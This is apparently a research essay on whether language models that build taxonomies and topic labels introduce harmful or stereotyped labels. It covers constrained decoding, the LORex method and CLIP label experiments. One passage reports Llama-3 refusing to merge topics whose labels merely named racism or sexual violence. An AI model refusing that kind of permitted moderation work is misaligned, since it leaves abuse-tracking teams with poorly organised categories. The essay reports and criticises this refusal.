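Augello and McCrae's work on adjectives suggests that harmful labels could also pass from language models into lexical resources. Princeton WordNet has hypernym links for nouns and verbs but not for adjectives, and McCrae, one of the developers of the Open English Wordnet, would like to use language models to add the adjective links.

The researchers translated 450 randomly chosen pairs into English from the Dutch and Polish wordnets, which do have such links. Two annotators reviewed every pair and kept 302. The researchers used 211 of these to fine-tune TaxoLLaMA and 91 to test it. When the model had definitions, fine-tuning raised its mean reciprocal rank from 25.8 to 33.3. This measure is 100 if the right answer always comes first in the model's list and 50 if it always comes second. The model was still wrong far too often to edit a dictionary unsupervised.

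Harm could enter at two points in this procedure. The annotators accepted a pair if the broader adjective could replace the narrower one in a sentence without contradicting it. Like WordNet's own test for synonyms, this checks meaning but not tone. To allow for several right answers, the researchers made a second version of the training data in which they counted every word in the hypernym's synset as correct. At least one adjective synset in Princeton WordNet, colored.s.02, includes an outdated word for Black people without a warning. If the fork still has that synset and a pair's hypernym is in it, the model would learn that the outdated word is as good an answer as any other in the synset.

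So far this is only a possibility. People chose all 302 pairs, and links for every adjective in the Open English Wordnet are only planned. The fork's developers also decide which changes to accept. But thousands of suggested links would be much harder to review than a few hundred, and even the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. If a harmful link got through, the next model trained on the database would learn it as if an expert had chosen it, although it came from a model that had itself learned from WordNet.

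### Refusals, euphemisms and descriptions

Developers now train chat models to avoid insults, so these models probably propose slurs as category names less often than BERT or GPT-2 would. But this training can create new problems when the documents are about abuse.

*LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models merged similar topics from three collections of tweets, one of them about cyberbullying. Llama-3 often returned no answer when the topic labels mentioned racism, antisemitism, sexism or sexual violence. The labels only named these subjects, but that was apparently enough to stop the model from answering. A moderation team that relied on this system could end up with poorly organised categories for the abuse it was looking for.

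A model might also answer with a euphemism. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase sentences containing sensitive expressions, without telling it to tone anything down. The model occasionally refused when the original was extremely offensive. This is a sensible way to look for softening, but a paraphrase has to keep the meaning of one sentence, while a category name has to cover hundreds of documents in a few words, so a model might soften one more than the other.

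A good label for abusive material describes it without repeating it. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label 60 topics in posts from Truth Social and Reddit. The model received ten keywords and twenty typical posts for each topic. Two of the topics, which the researchers later merged, were about "Vulgar Political Insults". That label describes the posts without insulting anyone. A euphemism such as "Heated debate" would have hidden the reason for having the category.

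The prompt may be partly responsible for labels like this. For example, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) prints the instructions its researchers gave a model for naming groups of moderated posts. The instructions call for specific names that a non-specialist would understand, and give "Racial slurs in sport" as an example of a good answer. Neither study reports how often the labels were insulting, biased or too vague.

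*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of bias in safety-trained models. The researchers, who work for the AI-security company Enkrypt AI, gave about 45,000 prompts to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1. In one task the models filled a gap from a list, for instance by choosing which of four castes or communities "was considered pure and sacred". This task is a little like choosing a category from a list of candidates.

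On this task the models refused more often when the description was negative than when it was positive. For race, they refused 13.6% of negative prompts and 3.4% of positive ones. For caste, they refused 8.7% of negative prompts and 1.0% of positive ones. When they did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group. If models behave similarly when they build taxonomies, they may refuse more often to place one group under "criminal" than to place another under "elite", although both placements are stereotyped.

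Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety-trained models resist stereotypes in obvious tests of bias but repeat them in subtler ones. Their own averages only partly support this. Models gave stereotypical answers 98% of the time when they had to choose between two groups for a position of authority, a very obvious test, and 82% of the time when they completed sentences. The results do show that measured bias depends heavily on the task. GPT-5.4-mini gave stereotypical answers 100% of the time on the first task and 57% on the second, so neither result would have been a good guide to the other.

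### What the taxonomy papers measured

For the same reason, none of these percentages can be used to estimate the rate for category names. The 4.3% in HONEST comes from old models completing sentences about men and women. COMeT's 37.4% includes compliments, and Kumar and colleagues' figures leave out refusals and often come from forced choices. No published study seems to have measured how often current models propose harmful categories, topic labels or hypernyms.

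The taxonomy papers warn about offensive or biased content without measuring it. Chen and colleagues note that WordNet contains offensive and discriminatory content, and that automatic systems can "reflect and exacerbate" the biases in their training text. However, their scores measure only how well the model's links match those in existing taxonomies, so it remains unclear whether the model did either. Mukku and colleagues didn't test their warning either, and Mishra and colleagues mention offensive words in WordNet but give no count.

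Nobody can calculate how much any of these systems amplifies harmful terms, because the share of harmful terms is unknown in both the source and the output. The source's share would not be hard to measure. Chen and colleagues have published their data, and their 114 English test hierarchies contain about 2,260 terms, few enough for a small team to read in a few days. If 3% of the terms were harmful, that would be about 70, enough to detect a model that doubled the share but probably not one that raised it by a tenth.

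## How a model is restricted to a fixed vocabulary, and what that guarantees

Mishra and colleagues tried to keep offensive hypernyms out of their results by letting the model choose only among terms already in the seed taxonomy. A developer can restrict a model to a fixed vocabulary in four ways: list the permitted labels in the prompt, calculate the probability of each one, block all other output as the model writes, or let it write freely and replace its answer with the closest permitted label. Listing the labels in the prompt guarantees nothing, because the model may not follow the instruction. The other three methods always produce a permitted label, though not necessarily the same one.

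### Listing the candidates in the prompt

Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, tested how often six open models chose a label from a given list. Each model received a short text, the labels, and the instruction "Select exactly one of the following options." On bank customers' questions, which have 77 possible labels, Gemma3 12B gave a listed label 99.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B only 6.6%. Only eight of the 24 combinations of model and dataset reached 95%. Letting the model reason before it answered had unpredictable effects. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's share from 6.6% to 77%, but on a different dataset it cut Gemma3 12B's from 99.5% to 36.6%.

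Models in working systems also sometimes use labels that aren't on the list they were given. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a large collection of mathematical text, used a model to sort documents into seven topics "from this list only", and changed the model's occasional off-list answers to "other". *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand what people mean, describes the same problem with lists of emotions.

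Larger models probably give fewer labels from outside the fixed vocabulary. A program can also check each label against the vocabulary and reject any that isn't in it. This ensures that every accepted label comes from the vocabulary, but leaves some items without a label.

### Scoring each candidate

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the text so far. For a prompt x, the probability of a label y made of N tokens is the product

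P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_{N−1})

If a model gives "water" a probability of 0.5, and "pollution" after "water" a probability of 0.8, then "water pollution" scores 0.4. A program can calculate this score for every permitted label and choose the label with the highest score. Because the program scores only permitted labels, it can't choose one that isn't on the list.

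If a label's score is the product of its token probabilities, longer labels tend to score lower because each extra token shrinks the product. This can put respectful terms for people at a disadvantage, since they are often longer than the words they replace. For example, "person of short stature" has more tokens than "dwarf". Scoring labels by the average log probability of their tokens removes most of this disadvantage.

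Scoring also lets a program enforce rules about the whole hierarchy. In *Prompting or Fine-tuning?*, Chen, Yi and Varró (2023) scored parent-child pairs and picked the best tree, as Chen, Lin and Klein had done, but used a small GPT model. Every taxonomy built this way had one root, and every other term had one parent. Chen, Yi and Varró also had GPT-3.5 write out all the links for a set of terms at once. GPT-3.5's links matched WordNet slightly better, but its taxonomies had 2.25 roots on average, even after a majority vote over five attempts.

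The drawback is that scoring every option takes too much computation when the vocabulary is very large. In *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) wanted a model to name the Wikipedia article a text refers to. Wikipedia had about six million titles, far too many to score one by one.

### Blocking tokens with a prefix tree

De Cao and colleagues' solution was constrained decoding with a prefix tree, also called a trie. The tree stores the permitted labels so that labels with the same beginning share a branch. Xu and Bouyarmane give an example with three labels, "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records", and a toy set of six tokens:

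```
start
└── medical
    ├── _bill ── ing     (medical_billing)
    ├── _cod ─── ing     (medical_coding)
    └── _rec ─── ords    (medical_records)
```

At each step, the program finds the model's position in the tree and assigns zero probability to every token that doesn't continue a branch from there.

| Text so far | Allowed next | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | medical | _bill, _cod, _rec, ing, ords |
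| medical | _bill, _cod, _rec | medical, ing, ords |
| medical_bill | ing | medical, _bill, _cod, _rec, ords |
| medical_cod | ing | medical, _bill, _cod, _rec, ords |
| medical_rec | ords | medical, _bill, _cod, _rec, ing |
| a complete label | end of answer | all six tokens |

The model can still choose any of the three branches after "medical", but it can't write "medical_insurance", however high a probability it gives that label. A real tokenizer has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and there are usually several ways to build a label from them, so the program has to work out which tokens fit at each point. The output is a permitted label unless a length limit cuts it off partway.

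This restriction can make a model more accurate. De Cao and colleagues' model scored an average of 79.6 out of 100 at matching names to articles when it could write anything. Limiting it to Wikipedia titles raised the score to 85.1, and limiting it to a short list of candidates for each name raised it to 88.8. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2023) applied the same technique to a task closer to taxonomy building, in which a model is given a few members of a class and must name more.

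Commercial services limit the number of permitted values. According to Xu and Bouyarmane, OpenAI accepted at most 1,000 in early 2026, Google's Gemini failed at about 120, and a time limit at Anthropic implied a maximum of a few hundred. WordNet has far more noun synsets than that, so anyone who wants a model to choose among them all has to make a shortlist first or run the model themselves. Xu and Bouyarmane's program can handle 100,000 labels. When they tried it on the 74,719 diagnosis codes that American hospitals use, every answer was a valid code, but the accuracy was 0%.

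### Replacing the answer with the nearest label

A program can also let the model write whatever it likes and correct the answer afterwards. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a system that labels personal data in web traffic. If the model invents a label l, the system turns it into a vector φ(l), does the same for every label in the vocabulary V, and picks the most similar:

nearest(l) = the label l′ in V with the highest cos(φ(l), φ(l′))

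A system can reject a label if even its best match in the vocabulary falls below a set similarity. Without a threshold, every label gets a category. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that sorts the risks companies disclose in annual reports. It assigns each risk to the nearest category "even when no appropriate category exists", and a language model then reviews the matches and removes bad ones.

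Replacing a model's answer with the vocabulary term that has the closest vector works well for spelling variants and plurals, but it is risky for names for groups of people. An outdated name usually has a vector very close to that of its modern replacement. If the model writes "Amazigh", the name that more and more of these people prefer, and the vocabulary has only "Berber", the program will probably change the answer to "Berber". A similarity threshold wouldn't help, because the two names refer to the same people and should score as a close match.

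### LORex step by step

LORex, a method by Mishra and colleagues, combines a list in the prompt with scoring. It ranks candidate parents and shows them to a model in batches.

A small BERT model called TEMPORA ranks the possible parents for each new term. LORex describes each possible parent's place in the hierarchy as text, such as "'water pollution' is child of 'pollution'", including its siblings and children. TEMPORA takes this text and the new term's definition as input and scores the pair. On the WordNet hierarchies, it ranked the correct parent first for 40.5% of the new terms and in the top ten for 79.4%.

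LORex then splits the ranked list into batches, typically of five terms, and uses the top three batches. Before asking for a parent, it has a Llama model check whether a batch contains anything relevant, and skips the batch if it doesn't. Skipping batches saves time but occasionally removes the right answer. In the WordNet test, LORex wrongly skipped 21 of 370 batches.

For each remaining batch, Mishra and colleagues use a second prompt to have Llama pick the parent from the list. Only an instruction restricts Llama to the list, and they describe no step that blocks other tokens. In CodeTaxo, Zeng and colleagues also rely on an instruction. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama often chose a closely related term when it should have answered NOT FOUND. The ranking makes this more likely because it fills each batch with similar terms.

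They added a verification step for this reason. LORex puts the path through the chosen parent into a new prompt, along with the paths through the other candidates. It scores each path by the average log-probability of its tokens t₁ to tₙ:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

If the highest-scoring path matches Llama's choice, LORex accepts the parent. If not, it removes that candidate from the batch and prompts Llama again, moving to the next batch when one runs out. For example, Llama put "pteridology", the study of ferns, under "biology", but the highest-scoring path ran through "botany", the correct parent.

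Verification probably enforces the restriction more strictly than the prompt does. Only paths through listed candidates get a score, so a parent that Llama invented could not match the one on the highest-scoring path. But Mishra and colleagues don't explain what their program does with such an answer.

LORex restricts only the choice of parents to a fixed vocabulary. The new terms come from outside the seed taxonomy, so if somebody supplies a slur as a new term, LORex will look for a parent for it. Other methods have no fixed vocabulary. *ReLTEx* (2026) has a model invent subcategories for an existing category, then uses a second prompt to judge each one, so whether an insulting name is accepted depends on that second step.

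### The guarantee, and what happens to the rest of the probability

If a program strictly enforces a vocabulary V, every label comes from V, so the model can use an insult as a label only if V contains it. This guarantee holds regardless of how capable or well behaved the model is, and safety training can't offer the same certainty.

It doesn't follow that harmful labels become rarer. When a program removes some of the model's options, their probability goes to the options that remain. Let m be the total probability that the model gives to labels in V before the restriction. Let h_in be the probability of harmful labels inside V, and h_out the probability of harmful labels outside it. An unrestricted model produces a harmful label with probability h_in + h_out. The restriction removes h_out, but the probabilities inside V now have to add up to 1, so the program divides each of them by m.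 The new probability of a harmful label is

h_in / m

In the two invented cases below, h_in is 0.10 and h_out is 0.05, and only m differs.

| | m = 0.95 | m = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless labels inside V | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Harmful labels inside V | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Harmless labels outside V | 0 | 0.70 |
| Harmful labels outside V | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a harmful label without the restriction | 0.15 | 0.15 |
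| Chance of a harmful label with the restriction | 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105 | 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40 |

With m at 0.95, the vocabulary already has the labels the model would use, and any others the model would have added are harmful. The restriction cuts the risk by almost a third. Mishra and colleagues seem to have this situation in mind. It is most plausible when the vocabulary is up to date and the model tends to invent bad labels.

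With m at 0.25, the model's most probable term is a modern one that V lacks, and this term accounts for the 0.70 outside V. Removing it redistributes its probability among the outdated and harmless names in V, and the risk rises from 0.15 to 0.40. This could easily happen with an old vocabulary, such as the WordNet hierarchies from 2014, when a newer name has replaced an older one. It could also happen with an up-to-date vocabulary if the model is given only a shortlist. LORex's top 15 candidates omitted the correct parent for up to one WordNet term in ten.

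For these values of h_in and h_out, the restriction reduces harm only if m is above two thirds. In general, m must be greater than h_in / (h_in + h_out), which means that harmful labels must make up a smaller share of the probability inside V than outside it. A safety-trained model that rarely invents insults has a low h_out, so the restriction reduces harm by less or increases it by more.

These figures assume that the program draws labels at random according to their probabilities. Many programs instead take the most likely label every time, which can make the outcome more extreme. Suppose m is 0.25, one outdated name has all of the 0.10, and three harmless labels have 0.05 each. The program would then choose the outdated name every time. Without the restriction, it would always have chosen the modern term.

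Nobody seems to have measured m for labels of people, but a similar result exists for computer code. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) examined a tool that restricted models to valid TypeScript code but supported only part of the language. The missing features pushed the models towards solutions they would otherwise have given a very low probability, and fewer of their programs worked correctly.

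### Does constrained decoding make models less accurate?

Researchers disagree about whether restricting a model to a fixed vocabulary makes its answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that the restriction can't lower the probability of the right answer, as long as the prompt stays the same and the right answer is permitted. At each step, the program divides the probability of each token it keeps by a number no greater than 1, so the probability of a permitted answer can't fall. They tested eleven open models on mathematics problems and letter puzzles, and found gains of up to 17.4%. They blame most of the losses in earlier studies on comparisons that changed the prompt as well as the decoding.

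The same proof applies to every permitted answer, so blocking other tokens can never make a slur in the vocabulary less likely. The proof also doesn't cover a vocabulary that lacks the right answer, which is the case when m is 0.25.

Xu and Bouyarmane's results mostly support Nguyen and colleagues. Xu and Bouyarmane's prefix tree gave the highest accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and it helped weak models most. But when Qwen3-8B had to choose among 150 kinds of request without reasoning first, the tree lowered its accuracy from 72.4% to 63.0%, although the prompt was the same and the right label was always available. The proof is about probabilities, whereas in this test the model took the most likely token at each step. The tree also prevented the model from writing answers that were close to a label but didn't match it exactly. Without the tree, the researchers matched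 such answers to the closest label, which may have turned many of them into correct ones.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, are more critical of constrained decoding. They measure the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step, which they call the feasible mass, α. It is like m, but for a single token. They measure the distortion at that step as

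log(1/α)

This is about 0.05 when α is 0.95, and 1.39 when α is 0.25. In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the answer, in a strict format. It answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. It got the problem right when it could first write a draft without restrictions and then convert it to the required format. Across six models and four datasets, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

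A draft might also help a model choose between permitted labels, but if the draft contains a modern name that isn't in the vocabulary, the model still has to replace it with a label that is.

### Blocking tokens can favour the wrong label

The formula h_in / m assumes that the program compares whole labels. A prefix tree usually works one token at a time, and this can give a very different result. *AdapTrack* (2025) shows why. With step-by-step blocking, the new probability of a permitted label s is its old probability divided by the product of the α values along its path:

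P_new(s) = P(s) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

Different labels have different paths, so the program divides their probabilities by different numbers, and an unlikely label can overtake a likely one.

Suppose a model must label a person who sells fruit from a cart. Its most probable label is "street trader", but V contains only "market seller" and "street thug". The numbers are invented, and each word is one token.

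| Label | In V? | Without restriction | Comparing whole labels | Blocking token by token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| street trader | no | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| market seller | yes | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| street thug | yes | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The model starts with "street" 62% of the time, mostly because "street trader" is a likely answer. The tree allows "street" because one permitted label, "street thug", begins with it, but the only word it allows next is "thug". This raises the probability of the insult from 2% to 62%. Comparing whole labels, with the same model and vocabulary, would have given it 5%.

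*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) has a similar example with strings of five digits, each 0 or 1. The permitted strings are 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1. If the model picks digits at random, each permitted string should come up one time in 17. With token-by-token blocking, 00000 comes up half the time, because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and 00000 is then the only permitted string left. The program checks whether a token can lead to a permitted string, but not how likely the model is to finish that string.

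One way to avoid this is rejection sampling, in which the model answers freely and the program discards answers until one is in V. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the standard of accuracy because it keeps the permitted answers in their original proportions. It takes 1/m attempts on average, or four when m is 0.25, so it is impractical when m is tiny. The paper's method uses a small statistical model to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a permitted answer. With 16 answers developed in parallel, the method raised accuracy on a test of calling software functions from 69.7% to 71.6%, but the most accurate version took about ten times as long per token as unrestricted generation.

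Taxonomy labels are short, so there are simpler solutions. De Cao and colleagues' program blocked tokens but did not divide the remaining probabilities by α. It also kept several partial answers at once, a technique called beam search, and ranked them by their original probabilities. In the fruit seller example, "market seller" would still have a probability of 0.38 and "street thug" 0.02, so "market seller" would be chosen as long as the program followed both beginnings. They also tried dividing the probabilities and found that it worked less well. With a shortlist of 15 candidates, as in LORex, a program can score every label without a tree.

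## Does a fixed vocabulary make a taxonomy unbiased?

Restricting a model to a list of permitted labels guarantees only that its labels come from the list. Mishra and colleagues claim more in the ethics statement of their LORex paper, where they write that limiting the model's choice of parents to the seed taxonomy "ensures that the generated hierarchies remain accurate and unbiased".

The paper reports no measurement of bias. Its experiments compare LORex's links with those in existing taxonomies and test the parts of the program separately, but they don't count harmful labels or links. The word "unbiased" therefore rests on an argument, which seems to need four premises:

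1. Harmful labels come from outside the vocabulary.
2. The vocabulary itself is clean.
3. Harmless labels make harmless links.
4. The vocabulary always has a label that fits.

### How accurate is LORex?

Mishra and colleagues measured LORex's accuracy. On the WordNet hierarchies, its best version chose WordNet's own parent for 49.5% of new terms, more than any of the twelve older methods they tested. It did better on taxonomies of food (55.3%), science (64.7%) and the environment (67.3%).

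Many of the wrong answers were close. The paper also reports Wu and Palmer similarity, which compares the chosen parent a with the recorded parent b by finding their closest common ancestor c:

similarity = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

In the science taxonomy, "biology" is on the fourth level and "botany" is directly below it. Putting the study of ferns under "biology" instead of "botany" scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 5), or 0.89. LORex averaged 0.845 on WordNet.

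This score measures how far apart two categories are, not how much harm a mistake does. Suppose "person" is on the fifth level of a taxonomy, with "patient" and "offender" directly below it. A program that files people with an illness under "offender" instead of "patient" scores 2 × 5 / (6 + 6), or 0.83, which is about LORex's average.

A program can score as accurate by agreeing with an existing taxonomy and still be biased. One of LORex's errors shows how accuracy and avoiding bias can conflict. The science taxonomy puts "eugenics" under "genetics", but the Llama model rejected a batch of candidates that included "genetics", which Mishra and colleagues list as a failure. They blame such errors on unclear definitions, and nothing suggests that the model objected on moral grounds. Still, a historian might well object to the recorded link, since it presents a discredited programme for breeding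 "better" people as a branch of science.

### Do harmful labels come from outside?

A fixed vocabulary works best against labels that a model makes up, because a program that strictly enforces the list blocks every insult that isn't on it. Lexicographers at least reviewed WordNet's entries, while nobody reviews a model's answer before it appears.

However, safety-trained models probably don't invent many insults, so the ones already in the seed may be the larger problem. Restricting the model to a fixed vocabulary doesn't remove those insults, and can make them more likely to appear.

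LORex also uses text from outside the seed. Mishra and colleagues used GPT-4o to fill in missing definitions and correct mislabelled or corrupted ones, and gave definitions to both the ranking program and the Llama model. A prejudiced definition could therefore influence which parent LORex chooses, even though every possible parent comes from the seed.

### Is the vocabulary clean?

The ethics statement itself casts doubt on this by acknowledging that WordNet may contain offensive words.

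The premise is much more reasonable for a narrow subject than for WordNet's categories of people, where most contentious terms have no warning. LORex's seed taxonomies for the environment and science have 261 and 429 terms, so one person could read either list in an afternoon, and the examples in the paper are mostly words such as "ocean" and "botany".

It is also unclear what "clean" should mean. Mishra and colleagues' list of potentially offensive words includes religious groups and law enforcement agencies, which a general taxonomy needs. Keeping these words is reasonable, but a program could still put a religion under the wrong parent.

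### Can harmless labels make a harmful link?

If every permitted label is an ordinary word, no category name will be a slur, which is a benefit. LORex also gives the model definitions and paths to the root, so it has more information than a name's associations. For most terms, such as "Arctic Ocean", a wrong parent would be silly but not harmful.

For terms about people, though, a label from a fixed list can still be offensive when applied to the wrong group. Suppose a health charity's taxonomy has "person" at the top, with "patient", "employee" and "offender" below it, and somebody adds "person with schizophrenia". "Patient" is a fair parent for most purposes, and "person" is the safest. "Offender" would be a slander, but a program that allows only labels on the list would still accept it. LORex's verification step might also miss the mistake, because the same Llama model chooses the parent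 and supplies the probabilities for checking it. If the model associates schizophrenia with crime, both steps could go wrong in the same way.

There is good evidence that models make stereotyped choices between harmless words. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted a psychological test in which people sort words into categories. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two names or group labels after each. In one example, GPT-4 had to write "boy" or "girl" after fourteen school subjects. It wrote "boy" after five of the seven sciences and "girl" after five of the seven humanities. The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

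5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

An even split scores 0, and a completely stereotyped answer scores 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 had done well on ordinary bias tests. In one benchmark, for example, it correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions by responding that it didn't have enough information.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models, with and without a reasoning step before the answer. The table gives average scores across fifteen stereotypes.

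| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in two of the four families, although the first row compares two different models. It made no difference to Llama, the family that LORex uses. These averages probably overstate bias in general, because Apsel and Jones used only stereotypes for which the earlier study had found a consistent effect.

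Two other recent studies used the same kind of test. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", but showed no bias when asked directly. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on a Dutch youth language, and all seven linked its words with names that suggest a migration background, and standard Dutch with other names. This finding is harder to interpret because the link may partly reflect who speaks the language.

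The test measures associations, such as whether a model pairs "boy" with "physics", but a hypernym link means that one thing is a kind of another. The test's scores therefore can't be used to predict how often a taxonomy builder would produce a stereotyped placement. The test does show that a model given only polite words can still make prejudiced choices among them.

### Does a fitting label always exist?

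In a hierarchy with a single root, there is always a correct parent, however vague. Anyone can go under "person", and every noun in WordNet can go under "entity". LORex also lets the model answer NOT FOUND, so in principle the model never has to choose a bad parent.

In practice, LORex's design discourages the model from answering "person" or NOT FOUND. The prompt asks for the most specific category that fits, and the model sees only a few candidates at a time, so "person" may not be among them. The model also often picked a related term instead of answering NOT FOUND, so Mishra and colleagues added the verification step.

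With verification, the program returns "Not Found" if no batch produces an accepted parent, even if the model never gave that answer. Verification needs the full paths to work. When Mishra and colleagues had the model compare only the candidates' names, accuracy was lower than without verification.

Verification only partly solves this problem because it compares the candidates with each other, so one always ranks first. If none fits, LORex can still accept the least improbable one, as long as the model also picked it. The experiments couldn't show how often this happens because every test term came from the taxonomy, which still contained its correct parent. Real new terms, such as a group's newly adopted name, may have no good parent there.

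*Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) describes the same problem in multiple-choice questions, where leaving out a correct option biases models towards the options that remain. Forcing a choice can also bring out social prejudice. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models similar questions in two forms. One form asks about a single person ("Should the school hire Mary?"), and the other makes the model choose between Mary and James. Neither form gives enough information for a right answer.

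The bias score is the probability of the stereotyped answer minus that of its opposite, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the model always chooses the stereotype. On one set of gender stereotypes, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored about 0.06 when it judged each item separately and 0.77 when it had to choose, which means it chose the stereotype nearly nine times in ten. Larger models tended to show more bias of this kind.

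Offering models a neutral option helped only to a limited extent. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that models gave fewer definite answers when they had one, but those answers were still heavily skewed. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) reports a similar result. In its test, a model reads a biased text and must say what kind of person would find it acceptable, and the correct answer is "Unknown". Most models still named particular groups after the researchers made "Unknown" more prominent, but Qwen almost never named one, so models can evidently learn to use the neutral option.

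*Evaluating Second-Order Bias* also acknowledges that all such tests are limited by models' tendency to comply with whatever task they receive. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) goes further, arguing that forced choices can create preferences that a model doesn't otherwise have. In its experiment, a model appeared to value some countries above others when the scale had no neutral answer. This is a fair criticism of studies that try to discover a model's values. It matters less for taxonomies, because a harmful link does the same damage whether it comes from a lasting prejudice or from the format of the question.

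A better defence of LORex is that its questions usually have a right answer. Marcuzzi and colleagues found no significant difference between their two formats when the text contained enough information to answer the question. A clear definition might provide enough information to place a new term, so the risk is probably greatest for terms with poor definitions or no suitable parent.

It is unclear whether reasoning would reduce bias. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that it increased bias in forced choices, while Apsel and Jones found that it reduced bias for some models in the word test. The results may differ because one test is more obviously about prejudice than the other. LORex prompts the model not to explain its answer, so neither result applies to it directly.

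Another solution is to add labels for things that don't fit. Mukku and colleagues designed TaxCE to create catch-all topics, such as "general product dislike", so that it doesn't force vague complaints into specific categories. But they also criticise older systems for putting rare problems under "Other". If a taxonomy of people did the same, a small group could avoid a false label but end up in a category that nobody reads.

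### How the choice of labels changed CLIP's mistakes

A 2021 experiment shows how much a missing label can matter. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, turns a picture and a list of labels into vectors and picks the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. Anyone can write the list, and CLIP always picks a label from it.

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP label 10,000 photographs of faces, choosing from 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a racial category with a sex, four were for animals, mostly apes, and three were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP gave 4.9% of the photographs an animal label. The rate was about 14% for photographs of Black people and below 8% for every other group. CLIP gave a crime label to 16.5% of the photographs of men and 9.8% of the photographs of women.

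Children and teenagers were the most likely to get one of these seven labels, perhaps because nothing on the list described them well. The researchers therefore added "child" and ran the test again. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that the share of photographs with a crime or animal label fell from 35.0% to 4.3% for ages 3 to 9, and from 29.5% to 14.7% for ages 10 to 19. For adults it fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

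The model and the photographs were the same, so the extra label must have caused the change. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "class design", the choice and wording of the categories, can strongly affect a system's biases. But the new label helped only the people it described. Adults still got crime labels because those labels were still on the list, and removing them would have kept the model from giving them to anyone of any age.

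Including a correct label in the vocabulary doesn't always stop a model from choosing an offensive one. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested CLIP on 597 photographs of faces with the label "human being" and seven offensive ones. "Human being" was correct every time, but CLIP chose an offensive label for nearly 87% of the photographs. This may be because people often write "child" in captions but rarely "human being". If so, a correct but vague parent such as "person" may do little to keep offensive labels out of a taxonomy, because the model may choose something more specific.

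*DataComp* (2023) later repeated the original experiment with newly trained models of the same type, which gave animal labels to at most 0.1% of any group but still gave crime labels to a significant proportion of people. In *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues added fifteen negative, positive and neutral labels one at a time to see which groups received each one. One model, ALIGN, was more likely to choose "genius" for men than for women, so removing insults from a list doesn't remove all the bias.

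Some of these associations probably come from captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined a large public collection of pictures and captions used to train such models. Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the pictures would predict, and captions disproportionately linked Black and Middle Eastern people to crime. This matches the difference between men and women in the CLIP experiment but not the differences by race, since CLIP gave crime labels to 24.9% of white faces and 16.4% of Black ones. The reason may be that OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection.

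CLIP's error rates are weak evidence about LORex, which works with words and definitions instead of faces. But both systems choose from a list that somebody else wrote, and the CLIP results show that missing labels and harmful labels both matter.

### What a closed list can't see

A list of permitted parents doesn't restrict the new terms, so someone could submit a slur. If LORex placed it under the neutral name for the same people, and WordNet had the same link, the placement would count as accurate. The slur would then be in the taxonomy, and it would become a permitted parent if developers used that taxonomy as the seed for the next expansion.

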